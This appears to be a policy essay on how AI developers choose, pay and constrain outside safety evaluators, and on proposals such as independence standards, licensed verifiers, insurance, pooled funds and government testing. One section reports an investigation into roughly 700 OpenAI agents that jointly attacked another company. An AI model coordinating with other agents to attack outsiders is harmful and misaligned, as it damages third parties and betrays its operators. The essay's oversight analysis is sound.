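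Both companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible choices but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

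A developer can also refuse an evaluator. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons, and it offered broad access to another institute at about the same time. The public learned of this refusal because journalists reported it, but a refusal involving a less prominent evaluator might never become known.

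### A report that OpenAI could redact

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack is the best-documented case of a developer reviewing an outside report. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had coordinated the attack. They describe the terms in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

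OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording telling readers about each redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback.

The investigation was also narrow, covering only seven specific questions about a period of less than three weeks. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and some earlier incidents during training. A narrow scope can help a developer even if nobody edits the report, because readers may assume that the evaluators looked into everything important.

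A statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. One noted redaction removed details about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Readers can judge how much that omission matters because the report discloses it.

Edits to emphasis and tone are harder to judge, because readers cannot see the earlier draft. Some probably made the report clearer or more accurate, but others could have made a serious finding sound routine. Giving the unedited draft to a regulator or the company's board would let someone outside the negotiation compare the two versions without making secrets public.

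A commenter on the copy of the report posted to the LessWrong forum argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact it, withdraw the arrangement or refuse access next time. That fairly describes OpenAI's power, which it had without paying a fee, but the published report still included the unflattering finding that roughly 700 of the company's agents had joined an attack on another company.

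### Independence rules that evaluators wrote

Evaluators have proposed their own rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 requires the evaluator to be free of the developer's organizational or financial control and to disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

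The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further, calling for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings. Developers could redact reports only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or intellectual property. Evaluators would also have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, unfiltered communication with the company's board, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

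These terms would rule out much of the control that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought. They would also exclude evaluators that have large consulting contracts with the developer they evaluate, so whether Accenture qualifies to evaluate Anthropic would depend on what other business the two companies do together.

Many of the letter's signatories have an interest in its success. They include the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, which evaluate AI models, and the letter asks every frontier developer to embed organizations like theirs. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also signed. Many of the other signatories were university researchers. All the signatories acted in a personal capacity.

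The letter does not ask developers to disclose which evaluators they turned down or stopped using, which is an important gap. A developer could embed four evaluators this year, drop the strictest one next year, and still meet all five of the letter's conditions if the evaluator couldn't prove retaliation. A public register with the start and end date of every engagement, in the spirit of Sangiorgi and Spatt's remedy for rating shopping, would show that the developer had dropped an evaluator.

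In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also criticizes AEF-1's employment question for covering only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left last month or is considering a job offer can therefore answer "no". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests that arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

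In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a member of the team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. In another, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist omitted the recent OpenAI job.

AEF-1 also treats ties to competitors leniently. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. This conflict could lower a grade rather than inflate it, because Anthropic might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does little about family ties and friendships, donors' investments in AI companies, or evaluators' hopes for future access.

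In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines where the Forum's 12 member organizations get their money and staff. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that create supposedly independent evaluators, while employees move between these companies, charities and evaluators. Curi reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

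Brundage, whose proposed assurance levels have influenced this debate, has similar ties. He led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. According to The Decoder, AVERI's $7.5 million in funding came partly from employees of AI companies.

None of these examples shows that an evaluator softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own published disclosure. But the checklist does have gaps, because a reader who trusted the "no" would have been misled. Asking about the past four years would easily improve it. Banning everyone with a recent tie would have a larger drawback, since many of the few available specialists learned the work at those companies. Bak-Coleman mentions a compromise that American heart associations use for their medical guidelines, where an expert with a tie to a competing company may join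 the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

### A deadline for hiring auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they agreed in December to deadlines for carrying it out. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

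The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that signed a contract on December 31 and then gave its auditor little to examine would have met the hiring deadline. The White House announced the dates only four weeks in advance, which favored auditors that the companies already knew.

The accord also leaves the companies to decide what counts as an auditor. Desai points out that it does not say who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could approve safety controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and, where appropriate, accreditation, which are sensible but would also help Desai's own firm.

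### What a certificate is worth in law

Some lawmakers want governments to license private bodies to certify AI developers. Their bills usually call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO). The value of a certificate differs greatly among the bills.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Role of the verifier | Legal benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Each company hires an external auditor | None |
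| FRONTIER Act (federal), July version | Not law; its sponsor has since revised it | The largest developers must retain licensed IVOs | Helps the developer meet a legal duty |
| SB 813 (California) | Failed | Developers could choose to meet an accredited private body's standards | A shield from tort liability |
| SB 5 (Connecticut) | Law since May 2026 | A pilot program with up to five approved IVOs | Evidence of diligence in private lawsuits |

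The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have IVOs audit the largest developers' risk management and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. By December its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, had revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a verifier might have little to judge a developer against except the developer's own safety plan.

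California's SB 813 offered developers the largest benefit, protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they harm) if they met standards set by a private organization that the state attorney general had accredited. AI Frontiers lists the bill as having failed this session, though earlier news reports said lawmakers had passed it. AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

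Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The state's consumer protection department will run the pilot, and a policy institute will evaluate it and make recommendations. Verifiers will check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), so a certificate may reveal little about catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that different parts of the law take effect between October 2026 and January 2028.

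A company that is sued can use its Connecticut certificate to help show diligence, but Citizen Portal reports that the attorney general can still enforce the law against the company. A judge or jury could also hear evidence that the verifier was lenient and give the certificate less weight. If the certificate gave complete protection from liability, the court would have to accept it even if it were not credible.

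Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $2 billion lawsuit, and a 50% chance of losing it. Its expected cost is $100 million a year. A certificate that reduced its chance of losing to 40% would save it $20 million a year. One that shielded it completely from liability would save the full $100 million, far more than a basic audit costs. The developer would have good reason to look for a lenient verifier, and the people it harmed would bear the loss if the verifier was wrong.

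Supporters can reply that liability protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit, but it encourages better safety only if careless developers cannot get it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### The case for verifiers that compete

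Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of regulatory markets, the system of licensed private regulators that Bova and colleagues modeled. Dean Ball has proposed a version called private governance, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

Supporters argue that lawmakers and agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers, and that fixed rules will soon be out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists more easily and revise their tests as models changed. Competition would encourage them to find better and cheaper methods. The government could revoke the license of any verifier that let unsafe companies through, so verifiers would not have to compete on leniency.

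Some supporters have interests of their own, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Fathom backed SB 813, and its article *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes the approach it has helped write into legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists Ball as now working at OpenAI, which IVOs would audit under the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

The case for private verifiers depends on whether a government that cannot write good safety rules can still recognize a bad verifier. It could if outcomes are easy to observe, for example by comparing complaints about chatbots that different verifiers had certified. But to catch verifiers that missed a dangerous capability, the government would need the skilled staff whose shortage led it to use private verifiers.

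AI Frontiers objects that under all these frameworks, developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. A license sets a minimum standard, but developers could still shop among the license holders. Suppose a state licensed five honest verifiers and let developers keep failures private. The model from the earlier example, half a standard deviation below the pass mark, would then have an 84% chance of at least one pass.

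Lawmakers could reduce this problem without abandoning IVOs by requiring a verifier to notify the state when a developer first hires it, and requiring developers to explain publicly why they switched verifiers. This would make repeated attempts visible, but only taking the choice of verifier away from developers would stop them from choosing the most lenient one first.

### Letting insurers choose

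AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers with their own money at stake would assess the risk. Insurers could also charge riskier developers higher premiums instead of just passing or failing them.

The main objection is that insurers care only about losses they would have to pay. Suppose insurance covers up to $1 billion. One developer has a 10% chance of causing $500 million in harm, so its insurer expects to pay $50 million. Another has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm from the second developer is 20 times as large, but its insurer would expect to pay only $10 million and might charge it a much lower premium.

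A higher limit would help only if insurers had the money to pay such claims. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also points out that AI risks are global and systemic, unlike most car accidents. One flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once, and insurers would have little past data to estimate how likely that is.

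Insurers therefore seem better suited to common, limited harms such as data leaks or costly mistakes by AI agents. Some companies already hope to profit from this market. Desai reports that AIUC and an accountants' association now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a standard security examination. According to Bak-Coleman, AIUC's co-founder Dattani also sits on METR's board, so Dattani has a role in both AI insurance and evaluation.

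### A shared fund that assigns evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, to a common fund. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and move them to a different company after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society.

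At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, even the smallest contribution would pay for at least 15 basic audits, so money would probably not be the main constraint. The fund would also need enough qualified evaluators and a way to make developers give them access.

The proposal resembles Franken's plan for assigning credit raters, and it shares two features with the successful reform of pollution audits in Gujarat. Unlike the Gujarat reform, it relies on companies choosing to join and lacks the random rechecks that made careless work risky. Koivula and Tlaie do, however, call for standards, accreditation and a protected way to report interference.

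The proposed fund's biggest weakness is that the companies could influence it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Companies would no longer choose an evaluator for each audit, but they might help decide which evaluators were eligible. A company unhappy with the results could also threaten to stop contributing, unless a law required it to pay.

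Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute when the proposal appeared, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, developing tools for measuring AI risk. Organizations that do this kind of work could benefit from a large new fund. Anthropic's preference for pooled or government funding is more surprising, because either would reduce its control over evaluators.

### An overseer for the auditors

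Another option is to let private firms do the audits and have a public body supervise them, as the US does with auditors of public companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. The clearinghouse would not have to examine models itself, so it might need fewer specialists than a full regulator.

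The fee would be optional. Careful developers might join the scheme to show that they were open to scrutiny, but those with the most to hide could keep hiring their own evaluators. The scheme would work better if governments and large businesses refused to buy from developers that did not join.

Political control is a harder problem. The Federation argues in its own memo that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. A president who could direct the clearinghouse could influence which auditors it accredited, or send a friendly auditor to a favored company. Public rules for assigning auditors, or random assignment among qualified ones, would make favoritism easier to detect.

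Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that the talks grew out of an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises US stockbrokers. Such a body could hire experts and update its tests faster than a government agency. But a handful of developers could dominate it, and they would share an interest in tests they could all pass.

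### Government examiners

Government staff could also test the models. If testing were mandatory, this would remove the fee and the developer's choice of evaluator. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Trahan argued AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

The US already has a testing center in the Commerce Department, and its recent history shows the main risk. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Trump administration officials told the center to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out a new executive order. The center has since been renamed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns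 about their independence.

The White House also kept its framework for evaluating AI models private. Semafor reports that prominent groups on the left and right asked for its release. Nolan writes that critics fear a secret rulebook could give some companies a head start.

A government may have a good reason to keep a report secret, since details of a model's hacking capabilities could help criminals. It may also want to avoid embarrassing a company it considers important to national security. The public cannot tell which reason explains a missing report, just as it cannot tell why a developer removed a paragraph from a private evaluator's findings. A law could require the examiners to publish at least the name of each model they tested, the date and the overall verdict, and to give the full report to lawmakers of both parties.
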